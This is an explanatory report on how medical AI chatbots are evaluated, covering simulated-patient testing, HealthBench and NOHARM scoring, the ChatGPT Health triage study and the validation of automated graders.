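The slope, b, is the average number of points by which human accuracy rises for each one-point rise in simulated accuracy. Suppose simulated users score 30 points higher on one scenario than on another. With a slope of 1, the expected difference for real people is also 30 points. With a slope of 0.33, it is about 10 points, and with a slope of 0, the simulated score does not help predict how people will do.

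| Chatbot | Slope for dispositions | Slope for conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The disposition slopes look worse than they are because simulated accuracy was nearly always 0% or 100%. Accuracy among a varied group of people would not differ that much between scenarios, so a slope of 1 was never likely. A slope of 0.33 means people did about 33 points better on scenarios where the simulated users always succeeded than where they always failed. That difference would be useful if it were reliable, but only GPT-4o's interval is clearly above zero. The condition slopes are all about zero or below. Ten scenarios per line are too few to rule out a weak relationship, but none of the six intervals extends as high as 0.65.

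The researchers registered their plan for the human experiment in advance but added the tests without human participants later. They tried only one simulator, with short instructions and no variety of personas. The results are therefore strong evidence against that kind of simulator, which was in common use, but weaker evidence against the more elaborate ones that have followed.

### Are the results out of date?

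All three chatbots date from 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether the people using them would do better too.

Better medical knowledge alone would do little to help participants name conditions, because the models were already at 94.9%. If a newer model reached 100% and the later losses stayed in proportion, the share of participants who named a relevant condition would still be under 37%. To do much better, the newer model would have to ask better questions and state its conclusion more clearly. The objection is stronger for dispositions, because the 2024 models chose the right one only 56.3% of the time and had a lot of room to improve.

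*AIPatient Arena* offers some evidence, from simulated patients, on whether newer models ask better questions. It scores consultations from 1 to 5 on several skills. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.5, the score for diagnosis rose from 2.69 to 3.55 and the score for handling ambiguous replies rose from 2.78 to 3.22. But the score for covering the necessary information fell from 2.71 to 2.48, and GPT-5.5 did not ask about past medical history in about 93% of cases. The test limits the length of the consultation, which may explain some of the omissions. Gaps in the history matter because incomplete information was one of the main causes of failure in the Oxford study.

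Nobody appears to have published a re-run of the Oxford experiment with 2026 models, so nobody knows how large the gap is now. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) rated the chatbots' conversational skills, but it used the Oxford experiment's 2024 transcripts. A *Publisher Correction* changed only the axis labels of one figure.

Some public statements about the study go further than its evidence. In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Rebecca Payne, the study's lead medical practitioner, says that "AI just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". The experiment showed this only for three models from 2024, used by members of the public without a clinician. The evidence better supports the conclusion that developers should test with real users before launch, because that conclusion doesn't depend on how good any particular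 model is.

### Participants were acting

Real patients might do better than the participants, who were not ill and received £2.25 each to imagine symptoms they had read about. Some participants may not have tried very hard. A real patient can tell where the pain is by paying attention to it, while a participant can only look back at the text. Someone with chest pain also has more reason to read the chatbot's answer carefully.

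Other differences suggest that real patients might do worse. Participants had a clear description written by a doctor, while a real patient may not realize that a symptom is relevant, or may be too frightened or unwell to describe it. Bean and colleagues note that the study leaves out the stress of a possible emergency. They chose written scenarios to avoid putting anyone at risk, and they recommend more realistic tests once models succeed in this one.

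The acting is less of a problem for the comparisons within the study. The control group was acting too, so a lack of effort alone doesn't explain why it named more relevant conditions than the chatbot users did. The simulator also had an easier job because the simulated users worked from the same texts as the participants. It only had to imitate people playing patients, and it still did poorly. Only studies in clinics can show how closely those people resembled actual patients.

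### What simulation can find

Simulation is still useful for finding failures, which is easier than estimating how often they will happen. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice to a cooperative, articulate simulated patient, a developer has a defect to fix, whatever the simulator's faults. A pass is weaker evidence, since real users may be harder to help.

In CRAFT-MD, an early example, researchers led by Harvard Medical School and Stanford University tested four models on 2,000 vignettes, using a simulated patient and an automated grader. The models did well on exam-style questions but worse in conversation, where they often failed to ask the right questions and missed important parts of the history. Developers like the method because it saves time. According to Harvard Medical School, CRAFT-MD processed 10,000 conversations in two to three days, plus 15 to 16 hours of expert time, while doing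 the same with people would have taken an estimated 1,150 hours.

A good screen tests for particular dangers. In *MATRIX*, Lim, He and colleagues (2025) used a method from safety engineering. They listed 17 kinds of patient input that a history-taking system might meet, such as chitchat or an emergency outside its scope, and 28 behaviors that a safe system should show in response. They then applied a set of keywords for ways of failing to each behavior, which produced 40 hazardous scenarios. Their simulated patient, PatBot, acted out such scenarios with five language models in 2,100 conversations. PatBot has to create the dangerous situation convincingly, but it doesn't need to behave like an average patient because the coverage comes from the list of hazards.

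*SIM-UT* (2026) tested medical triage chatbots with simulated users who messaged over WhatsApp, some of whom played down their symptoms. In a representative exchange, the chatbot correctly told the user to seek emergency care, then withdrew that advice when the user made light of the symptom without adding clinical information. This kind of test can show a developer that the chatbot should hold its position, even without data on how many real patients play down their symptoms.

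Varying the patient also reveals weaknesses that don't show in an average score. In *DischargeBench*, anxious and distrustful patients understood less of their discharge instructions regardless of which model taught them. *VeriSim* (2026) adds realistic communication problems to simulated patients, which lowered the score of one medical model, Meditron-70B, from 78.4 to 62.8. Such tests can also be too hard. The simulated patient with the bulging disc never gave up a wrong self-diagnosis, and the researchers say their test may overstate the harm such beliefs do in routine use.

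### Realistic conversations are not enough

Most of the checks developers run on their simulators test whether the patient follows its instructions. *TeleMedBench* (2026), a test of online consultations, measures whether the patient's replies agree with the case record and whether the patient completes planned actions, such as asking a question or sharing a file. In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026), which evaluated a decision aid for antidepressants, an automated grader judged 96.6% of 8,210 medical details accurate, 1.1% inaccurate and 2.3% unsupported by the patient's profile. These checks are necessary because a simulated patient that invents a symptom, such as chest pain, makes the test invalid. But a simulator that recited its record word for word would pass them, even though reciting the record is one way simulated patients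 differ from real people.

Another common check is to ask experts whether the patient seems real. For *DischargeBench*, two emergency physicians talked to 48 simulated patients and rated how well each matched its assigned personality, education, health literacy, recall and medical condition. Lim and colleagues had a human factors researcher rank 28 transcripts by realism and held a workshop to learn what members of the public find realistic. Experts can spot an absurd patient this way, but they are comparing it with a description or with their own idea of a patient.

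Comparing simulated conversations with real ones is a harder test. *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence* (Matos, Buege and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,053 real conversations between patients and a chatbot and found wide variation in how people communicate and express emotion. The researchers then built a simulator with separate controls for medical content, emotional state, conversational strategy and style. Fifteen graders tried to tell its conversations from real ones and were right 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers used five personas to test how well four models judged urgency, the patient's communication style significantly changed some of the results.

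This is a clear advance on the short instructions used in Oxford. But a simulator can pass this test in every conversation and still misrepresent the population. For example, each transcript could look real even if every simulated patient were a version of the same calm, educated person. In coding and writing tasks, *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between the range of behavior in 24 simulators and that of real users. Combining pairs of simulators with complementary behavior was a first step towards closing it.

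Privacy rules also make real conversations hard to obtain. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) uses dialogue from patient actors as a practical substitute and acknowledges that it is an imperfect standard. For a claim about patient safety, it matters more whether the system under test gets the same results with simulated users as with real ones.

### How to validate a simulator

The Oxford study is a good template. *Large Language Models’ Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* has a similar design on a smaller scale: people and language models read the same four discharge summaries and answered the same ten questions, and each model played a person from a demographic group in the human sample. A developer or hospital could proceed as follows:

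1. Define the intended use and write scenarios that cover it, including emergencies and minor complaints. Keep some scenarios aside while tuning the simulator, and use only those for validation.
2. Recruit people who resemble the intended users in age, education and health literacy, and have them use the system on these scenarios.
3. Run the simulator on the same scenarios with the same version of the system, the same questions and the same scoring.
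4. Compare the average scores, the spread of results and the order in which scenarios and systems rank. Repeat the comparison for important groups of users.
5. Compare the conversations as well. If half of real users leave out an important symptom in their first message, about half of the simulated users should too.
6. Repeat the exercise after any change to the simulator, and after a major change to the system under test.

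The tester should set the pass marks before seeing any results. Otherwise, the tester could easily decide afterwards that a 14-point gap is close enough. The thresholds below are illustrations, and the right ones depend on the decision the results will inform.

| Comparison | Illustrative threshold | Result in the Oxford study |
|---|---|---|
| Average, dispositions | Within 5 points | 57.3% simulated, about 43% human |
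| Average, conditions | Within 5 points | 60.7% simulated, under 34.5% human |
| Spread | Unanimous results about as rare as in groups of ten real users | 26 of 30 unanimous |
| Ranking of scenarios | Rank correlation of at least 0.7 | Not reported; slopes of 0.20 to 0.33 for dispositions and about zero for conditions |

A slope reflects both whether the simulator puts scenarios in the right order and whether it exaggerates the differences between them. A rank correlation measures only the order, with 1 meaning a perfect match and 0 meaning no relationship.

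Which comparison matters most depends on how the tester will use the simulator. A developer choosing between two versions of a system can use a simulator that scores every system about 14 points too high, but not one that ranks them wrongly, even if its average is accurate. To estimate how many patients will get bad advice, the tester also needs an accurate average, and to find out who is most at risk, the tester needs the right spread.

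These comparisons require enough responses and enough scenarios. With 60 responses per scenario, as in each Oxford group, the margin of error on human accuracy is up to about ±13 percentage points. About 100 responses would reduce it to ±10. The number of scenarios matters even more for the ranking. With ten scenarios, an ordinary correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be distinguishable from chance at the usual 5% level, and with 30 it has to exceed about 0.36.

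Tests like this cost less than developers might expect, because members of the public don't need the training that patient actors do. The Oxford team paid its 1,298 participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 altogether, excluding the cost of the researchers' and doctors' time. It collected all the data in under eight weeks.

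## Checking what the score counts as harm

Even a perfectly realistic simulated patient is little help in judging safety if the scoring gives too little weight to dangerous mistakes. Many medical benchmarks, including OpenAI's HealthBench, award points for the good features of an answer and average them, so a model can miss an emergency and still get a respectable score. A newer benchmark, NOHARM, counts potentially severe errors separately. These occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Neither kind of score measures how often real patients are injured, and the dispute over a 2026 test of ChatGPT Health shows that this limit applies to bad results as well as good ones.

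### How HealthBench turns an answer into a number

HealthBench consists of 5,000 largely synthetic conversations. Each ends with a message from the user, and the model under test writes one reply. HLTH (2025) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped to develop the benchmark, which has 48,562 criteria for judging replies, or about ten per conversation. A criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. Positive points reward something a good reply should contain, such as advice to call an ambulance, and negative points penalize something harmful, such as a wrong dose. According to TechRound, a grader based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 marks the replies. The score for a conversation is:

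score = points earned / maximum possible points

The maximum score is the total of the points for the positive criteria. Suppose a user describes the symptoms of a heart attack, and the positive criteria are worth 10, 5, 5, 4 and 3 points, or 27 in all. The 10-point criterion is advice to seek emergency care. A reply that omits only this advice earns 17 points, or 63%. A reply that sends the user to hospital but misses both 5-point criteria, which might be an explanation and a question about medication, gets the same score, even though the first reply could lead to the user's death.

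A rubric can distinguish the two replies by including a penalty for failing to mention emergency care. Without that penalty, a reply that omits the advice only misses the points it would have earned for including it. Averaging then dilutes the loss, as in MedPI. If a new version of a model stopped giving the emergency advice in 50 conversations like this one, the score across all 5,000 would fall by less than 0.4 points.

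The design is clearly better than exam questions for comparing the general quality of answers. Nigam Shah of Stanford told Fierce Healthcare, in *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, that grading each reply against physician-written criteria is "a very good way to do such evaluations". But the result is not a reliable measure of safety. In 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reported OpenAI's claim that its models beat physicians on the test. A model can do that by writing fuller answers, whether or not it makes fewer dangerous mistakes.

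### Current scores and what OpenAI says they mean

OpenAI publishes HealthBench results in its system cards, the documents that report a model's test results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), published in August, gives these scores out of 100:

| Evaluation | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol before length adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 51.4 | 55.0 | 52.1 |
| HealthBench Hard | 22.9 | 31.4 | 27.1 |
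| HealthBench Consensus | 94.7 | 95.5 | 95.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 38.4 | 54.0 | 56.6 |

Hard is a set of difficult conversations, and Consensus uses only criteria that several physicians agreed on. As with MedPI, the scores are not the percentage of replies that were safe. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 4.5 points on Consensus, and a safety reviewer might learn more from that loss if OpenAI listed which criteria the model missed and what could have happened to the patient as a result.

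HealthBench adjusts scores for length because a longer answer has more chances to meet positive criteria. It subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds the same amount for every 500 below. GPT-5.6 Sol's replies averaged 1,514 characters, which added 2.9 points to its raw score of 52.1. The adjustment is sensible, since padding doesn't help patients, but it also affects the measured progress between models. GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 Instant by 3.6 points after adjustment and by only 1.2 before it. About two-thirds of the reported gain therefore came from shorter answers, which are easier to use but not necessarily safer.

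HealthBench Professional, released in 2026, uses clinicians' real chats instead of synthetic conversations. This makes the questions more realistic and seems to separate models better. From GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.6 Sol, scores rose by 21.1 points on Professional but by only 5.4 on HealthBench. Each criterion is still worth between −10 and 10 points, so a high total is still possible despite a serious omission. Because the users are clinicians, who know which facts to include and can often spot a bad answer, a good result is more relevant to a tool for doctors than to one that patients use alone.

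OpenAI describes HealthBench as "an evaluation of health performance and safety" and HealthBench Professional as a test of capability and safety in clinicians' use. It says the August results reflect "improved health performance". It does not specify a score at which a model would be safe for patients, so a hospital should not attribute such a threshold to the company. Published scores can also change. OpenAI released the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and revised its HealthBench values on September 22 because it had misconfigured the evaluations.

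### How NOHARM counts severe errors

NOHARM is based on the harm that could follow if a doctor acted on the model's advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) draws its cases from 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which primary care physicians sent specialists written questions about patients. Physicians selected promising cases and changed details to protect the patients' identities. Specialists then approved 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties.

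Eight language models suggested both good and bad ways to manage each case. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 4,249 options, such as ordering a particular test, starting a drug or sending the patient to the emergency department. Three physicians rated each option from 1 to 9. A rating of 1 means that carrying out the action could cause severe harm, and a rating of 9 means that omitting it could. Ratings of 4 to 6 mark uncertain options, which count as harmless whether or not they are carried out. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

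In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a dangerous reaction to a cancer drug infusion and wanted to continue the treatment. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested giving the next infusion more slowly, with drugs to prevent a reaction. GPT-5.5 advised canceling it, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist. Wu and colleagues present Gemini's answer as the weaker one. Its central recommendation is unsafe, although it includes sensible monitoring that could earn points on an ordinary rubric.

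The benchmark's main score combines two measures. Precision is the share of the model's recommendations that experts rated appropriate, and recall is the share of appropriate actions that the model recommended. Both give mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24. The score, called F1, is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

To compare this with HealthBench, suppose that physicians rated the five criteria in the heart attack example as severe, moderate, moderate, mild and mild if omitted. The weights add up to 42. If everything the two replies do recommend is appropriate, they score as follows:

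| Measure | Omits emergency advice | Omits both 5-point criteria |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench score | 63% | 63% |
| NOHARM recall | 43% | 62% |
| NOHARM F1 | 60% | 76% |
| Severe error | Yes | No |

The weights separate the two replies, but the dangerous one still gets an F1 of 60%, so weighting alone doesn't solve the problem. The bottom row is the most useful for safety because good recommendations there can't cancel a severe error. The researchers chose the weights partly because they kept the ranking of models stable, and the weights are not a medical judgment that one severe harm is as bad as 24 mild ones.

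### How often the models made severe errors

The latest version of the study, from 2026, focuses on 20 general language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. The researchers ran them on the 100 cases and on 1,000 variants with altered details. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. Having other models review an answer sometimes helped, but only if the final reviewer was a strong model. In the first version, from December 2025, the researchers tested 31 models, and the highest rate was 22.2%. How often a model made severe errors correlated only moderately with its scores on other benchmarks.

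More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. This weakens any safeguard that relies on a doctor reading the answer, because a missing test is harder to notice than a wrong drug. However, the automated grader was strict and often counted an action as missing when it was only implied. Many omissions also concerned counseling or follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told.

Wu and colleagues also scored a hypothetical doctor who did nothing, and found that doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. The worst system's rate was about a third lower than that, and the best system's was about 92% lower. A patient who can't see a specialist might therefore be better off with a flawed system than with no advice, although the fair comparison is with the care that patient would actually get.

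In the same study, 101 generalist physicians managed six cases each, two with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Access to AI improved their scores, but they often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. If they had added all its suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than the AI, because their plans included some appropriate actions that it had missed.

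The researchers call these percentages indicators for the selected cases "rather than real-world clinical event rates", so they don't show how often patients are injured. The cases were mostly puzzling outpatient problems chosen for their clinical significance, and the researchers counted errors as if a doctor would treat the AI's answer as complete. The results are still good evidence about which systems leave out important actions.

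### Setting separate limits for dangerous errors

A developer can avoid hiding dangerous errors in an average score without building a benchmark as elaborate as NOHARM. For triage, it can report under-triage (advice that is not urgent enough) separately from over-triage (advice that is too urgent). Over-triage can waste money and crowd emergency departments, but under-triage can delay lifesaving treatment.

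*Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* did this for PHA, a symptom guidance system, with limits set before the test. PHA met its limit for over-triage but failed its limits for under-triage, both for urgent cases and for cases needing a less urgent appointment. Physician reviewers still found its recommendations generally appropriate. The separate limits showed the developer what to fix first, when a single score for advice quality could have made PHA look ready for the next stage.

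The size of the high-risk group also matters. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three chatbots on respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of all 150 cases but 8% of the 50 high-risk ones. The high-risk rate was 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. ChatGPT-5.5's 8% represents only four cases, so even if all 50 are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 19%.

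### Why small tests miss rare harms

Suppose a test finds no severe errors at all. The true rate could still be well above zero, because a short test can easily miss a rare event. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

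The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 500 conversations without a severe harm, the bound is 3/500, or 0.6%, so this perfect result is compatible with up to 6,000 severe harms per million conversations.

| Clean cases in a row | Upper bound on severe harms per million |
|---|---|
| 100 | 30,000 |
| 500 | 6,000 |
| 5,000 | 600 |
| 30,000 | 100 |
| 300,000 | 10 |

If a model made no severe errors on NOHARM's 100 base cases, its true rate of severe errors on similar cases could therefore still be as high as 3%. With no severe errors on all 5,000 HealthBench conversations, the rate could still be as high as 600 per million, which is a lot for a product with millions of users. The true rate may be far lower than these bounds, but the test results can't show that it is.

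The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble real use. If 1% of real users have chest pain but none of the test cases include it, the test provides no evidence about chest pain, however many conversations are clean. The calculation also depends on the grader recognizing harm, because any omission the grader overlooks counts as a clean case.

Developers can learn more from a limited number of cases by testing dangerous situations directly. Suppose one real conversation in 200 involves an emergency. If a system handles 500 varied and realistic emergencies without a miss, the upper bound on its miss rate in emergencies is 0.6%, or at most 30 missed emergencies per million conversations overall. A random sample of 500 ordinary conversations would include only two or three emergencies. These bounds cover only missed emergencies, so the developer would need other cases to test for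 dangerous drug advice and other severe harms.

### The ChatGPT Health triage test

A clean result on a simulated test is weak evidence of safety, and a bad result also needs care before it is treated as proof of danger. One example is a test of ChatGPT Health, the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) reported that the tool under-triaged 52% of emergencies.

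The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They ran each version 16 times, changing the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care, which produced 960 responses. The tool chose one of four letters: A for staying at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department. Three physicians had set the correct answers using clinical guidelines.

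Half of the 60 vignettes had a single correct answer, and the tool under-triaged in 9% of the 480 responses to them. But only four of these vignettes had D as the correct answer, and for those the tool chose C in 33 of 64 responses (52%). The 9% average obscures these errors, which matter most. The tool also over-triaged in 65% of the responses for people who could have stayed at home, though it sent none of them to the emergency department.

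The 52% is an average of very different results. The four vignettes came from only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplement lists the misses for each scenario, along with those for four textbook emergencies the researchers added later: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the main artery from the heart.

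| Scenario | Misses with test results | Misses with symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Four textbook emergencies | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

The tool missed the emergency in 88% of the asthma responses, 16% of the ketoacidosis responses and none of the others. In the asthma case, it identified the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing, but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the tool recognizes classic emergencies but performs poorly when the danger lies in how a condition will develop. This is plausible, but two scenarios are too few to establish it.

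The textbook emergencies also show how repeated cases can mislead. The 128 clean responses came from only four scenarios, and changing the patient's race or family comments made little difference to most answers. If each response counts as a separate test, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 2.3% on the failure rate, but if each scenario counts as one test, the exact formula gives 53%. The right figure depends on how much new information the repeats add, but it is probably much closer to 53% for predicting performance on a fifth kind of emergency. A reviewer made the same objection in the study's peer review file, writing that the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times" if the variations don't affect its output.

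The study also found a fault in ChatGPT Health's crisis banner, which is supposed to appear with a link to a crisis line when a user may be at risk of suicide. For one patient who had suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when no laboratory results were given and in none of the 16 when normal results were included. A normal blood test should not make the banner disappear, however often such conversations happen. The banner appeared at least once in only four of 14 suicide-related vignettes.

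### The answer format changed the result

An OpenAI spokesperson objected to the study's method, telling Medical Economics that people don't typically use ChatGPT Health this way and that it is built to ask follow-up questions over several messages. The researchers had prompted the tool to rely only on the information given and to choose a lettered answer even if it would normally ask for more information.

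Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format matters. They ran the original 60 vignettes, without the 16 variations, on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also rewrote the vignettes in a patient's words, keeping the same facts, and let the models answer either with a letter or freely in prose. Two language models then converted the prose answers to letters. On the four emergency vignettes, the results were:

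| Wording | Answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 16.7% |
| Original | Prose | 35.4% |
| Patient's words | Letter | 20.8% |
| Patient's words | Prose | 50.0% |

Letting the models answer naturally made the measured rate worse. All the prose answers that counted as under-triage fell into category C, but many gave more urgent advice than that category suggests. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, see a doctor that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. Converting this advice to a single letter leaves out the instructions on immediate testing and when to seek emergency care, which might save the patient.

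Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health in their region, so these results don't clear it. The models also gave a new answer in each format, so the experiment can't separate a change in the advice from a change in how the graders scored it. An earlier version of the paper blamed the format instead of the models' ability, but the researchers have since withdrawn the general claim that natural conversation rescues performance. The results are still strong evidence that a triage rate from one format should not be relied on alone.

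The answer key is also in dispute. The physician who audited the replies for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not agree that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department. Three physicians in the original study had agreed on that answer, and guidelines supported them, so one dissenting opinion is not enough to overturn it. But 28 of the 33 misses were in the asthma case, so accepting C there would lower the emergency under-triage rate from 52% to 8%.

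### From a bad score to real harm

Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that the tool is unlikely to do better with real users, because they give less complete information than a vignette. Many participants in the Oxford study of chatbot users did leave out important symptoms. But a chatbot that asks good questions could recover some of that information, and the triage test did not allow questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test in which the chatbot can ask questions and receive prewritten answers. This would be a fairer test and would avoid the problems of a simulated patient, although the scriptwriters would have to anticipate the chatbot's questions.

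Even with an accurate under-triage rate, estimating harm would require knowing how many people with emergencies ask a chatbot and what they do with its advice. One of the study's reviewers thought most such people would call an ambulance. Ramaswamy replied that some will use the tool because it is free, always available and does not turn emergencies away.

The triage test also had no comparison group. Some people who consult ChatGPT Health would otherwise have searched the internet, asked a relative or waited. In the Oxford study, people using their usual sources often chose the wrong course of action, so a tool that makes serious mistakes could still leave users better off. But it could also persuade people to stay at home who would otherwise have gone to hospital. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji, a patient safety specialist at the University of California,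 San Francisco, who also worked on NOHARM, argues that the decisive test for such tools will be how they perform in real-world triage. He thinks human clinicians still have the advantage there.

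## Checking the automated grader

A language model graded many of the answers behind the scores discussed so far. If it passes dangerous answers, those scores are too high. Developers usually validate such a grader by showing that it agrees with physicians about as often as physicians agree with one another. In 2026, several research groups tested graders more directly by planting known errors in good answers and counting how many the graders caught. Graders that had the full record caught most wrong doses and wrong patients but were poor at noticing missing information. Rubric scores often stayed the same when an answer contained a dangerous mistake that no criterion covered.

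### How a grader works

The grader's prompt contains instructions, the text to mark, the criteria and the answer format. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that nearly all relied on the prompt's wording to shape the grader's behavior. Some also supplied worked examples or medical guidelines, or had several models vote.

The grader may score an answer on a scale, choose the better of two answers or make a yes-or-no decision. HealthBench uses yes-or-no decisions. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which applied HealthBench's method to the AI summaries in Google's search results, describes the procedure. For each criterion, GPT-4.1 receives a separate request with the conversation and decides whether the reply meets it. GPT-4.1 never grades the reply as a whole. Software adds up the points.

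Developers automate grading because it would take people so long. HealthBench has 48,562 criteria, so a physician who spent one minute on each would need about 800 hours to grade a single model. *Artificial Authority*, a review of automated graders, describes a test in which the grader took 22 seconds to score each health-record summary and physicians took around 10 minutes. The grader's scores also agreed closely with the physicians'.

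### HealthBench's check of its grader

OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's decisions with those of physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 186 physicians made 60,896 judgments on 29,511 cases. Each case paired a reply with one of 34 "consensus" criteria, and usually two physicians judged it. OpenAI measured agreement with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "met" and "not met". As in NOHARM, F1 combines precision and recall. For each verdict, precision is the share of the grader's decisions with that verdict that matched the physician's, and recall is the share of the physician's decisions with that verdict that the grader matched.

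Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", and a value of 1 means perfect agreement. The averaging is important because the physicians' verdict was "met" 77% of the time. A useless grader that always answered "met" would have an F1 of 0.87 for "met". Its F1 for "not met" would be 0, which would lower its macro-F1 to 0.44.

GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, which is close to the physicians' level of agreement with one another. *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the check on 3,000 cases and got a similar score, 0.707. *MeditronFO* (2026) used Google's Gemma-4-31B as the grader and reported 0.698 for it and 0.672 for the physicians.

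A grader with a macro-F1 of about 0.7 can still make many errors. Suppose a physician marks 77 of 100 replies "met" and the other 23 "not met". If the grader marks ten of those 77 "not met" and ten of those 23 "met", its macro-F1 is still 0.72.

Physicians themselves would disagree about some of those ten replies. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases overall and in 25.8% of those about emergency referrals. They mostly agreed on clearly good or bad replies and split over borderline ones, so no grader could agree with every physician.

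But a grader can match the physicians' level of agreement while making different and worse mistakes, because Macro-F1 doesn't weight disagreements by how serious they are. If the grader passes a reply that fails to send a heart attack patient to hospital, that counts as one disagreement, the same as when two physicians differ over whether a reply expressed enough uncertainty. There may also be few such dangerous cases in the data.

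OpenAI's check also covered only the 34 consensus criteria, not the criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations. Those conversation-specific criteria made up 85% of the ones *Does the Citation Matter?* used to grade Google's summaries.

Two graders with similar agreement can also produce different scores. On HealthBench's Consensus subset, *MeditronFO*'s grader scored one of OpenAI's models 6.4 points lower than OpenAI's grader, GPT-4.1, did. This difference is eight times the gap between GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same subset, so a buyer shouldn't compare scores from different graders.

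Automated graders can be too strict or too lenient, and a buyer can't assume which. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, tested nine candidate graders, and all nine gave stricter marks than the physicians had agreed on. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), graders were too lenient in most comparisons.

### High agreement can hide missed errors

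*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on German hospital documents that experts had already assessed. One task was to flag errors in letters to cancer patients. The most sensitive setup missed 10% of the errors that the experts considered major or critical (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%), and the least sensitive missed 87%.

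The setup that caught the most errors also had the lowest overall agreement with the experts, because it raised many false alarms. A hospital that chose its grader by agreement alone would have rejected the one best at finding dangerous errors.

Other results from the same study are also worrying for anyone who relies on averages. On rating scales, the graders differed most from the experts on items where the experts were unanimous. One of the better graders usually overrated the accuracy of reports. In comparisons of discharge summaries, it chose the human-written one 66% of the time, while the experts did so 85% of the time. A bias like this could inflate the AI's score in any test that compares it with physicians' written answers. The study covered only one hospital and did not include commercial models such as GPT or Claude, which may do better.

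*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) cites a second 2026 study in npj Digital Medicine, in which Gershon and colleagues found that physicians and graders agreed less on clinical reasoning and safety than on text-based criteria. If that finding holds, a grader's average agreement across all criteria will overstate its reliability on safety.

Automated graders can do much better when the task is narrow. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* used 1,285 real exchanges in which 112 Mayo Clinic patients asked an AI assistant about their procedures. The grader and the physicians agreed on 93.1% of them, with a kappa of 0.85. When the grader only had to decide whether an answer was correct, its sensitivity was 94.6% and its specificity 90.2%. If "positive" means a correct answer, as seems likely, the grader passed about one in ten of the answers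 that physicians judged wrong. This is a good result for routine monitoring, but the danger depends on which wrong answers the grader passed.

### A test with planted errors

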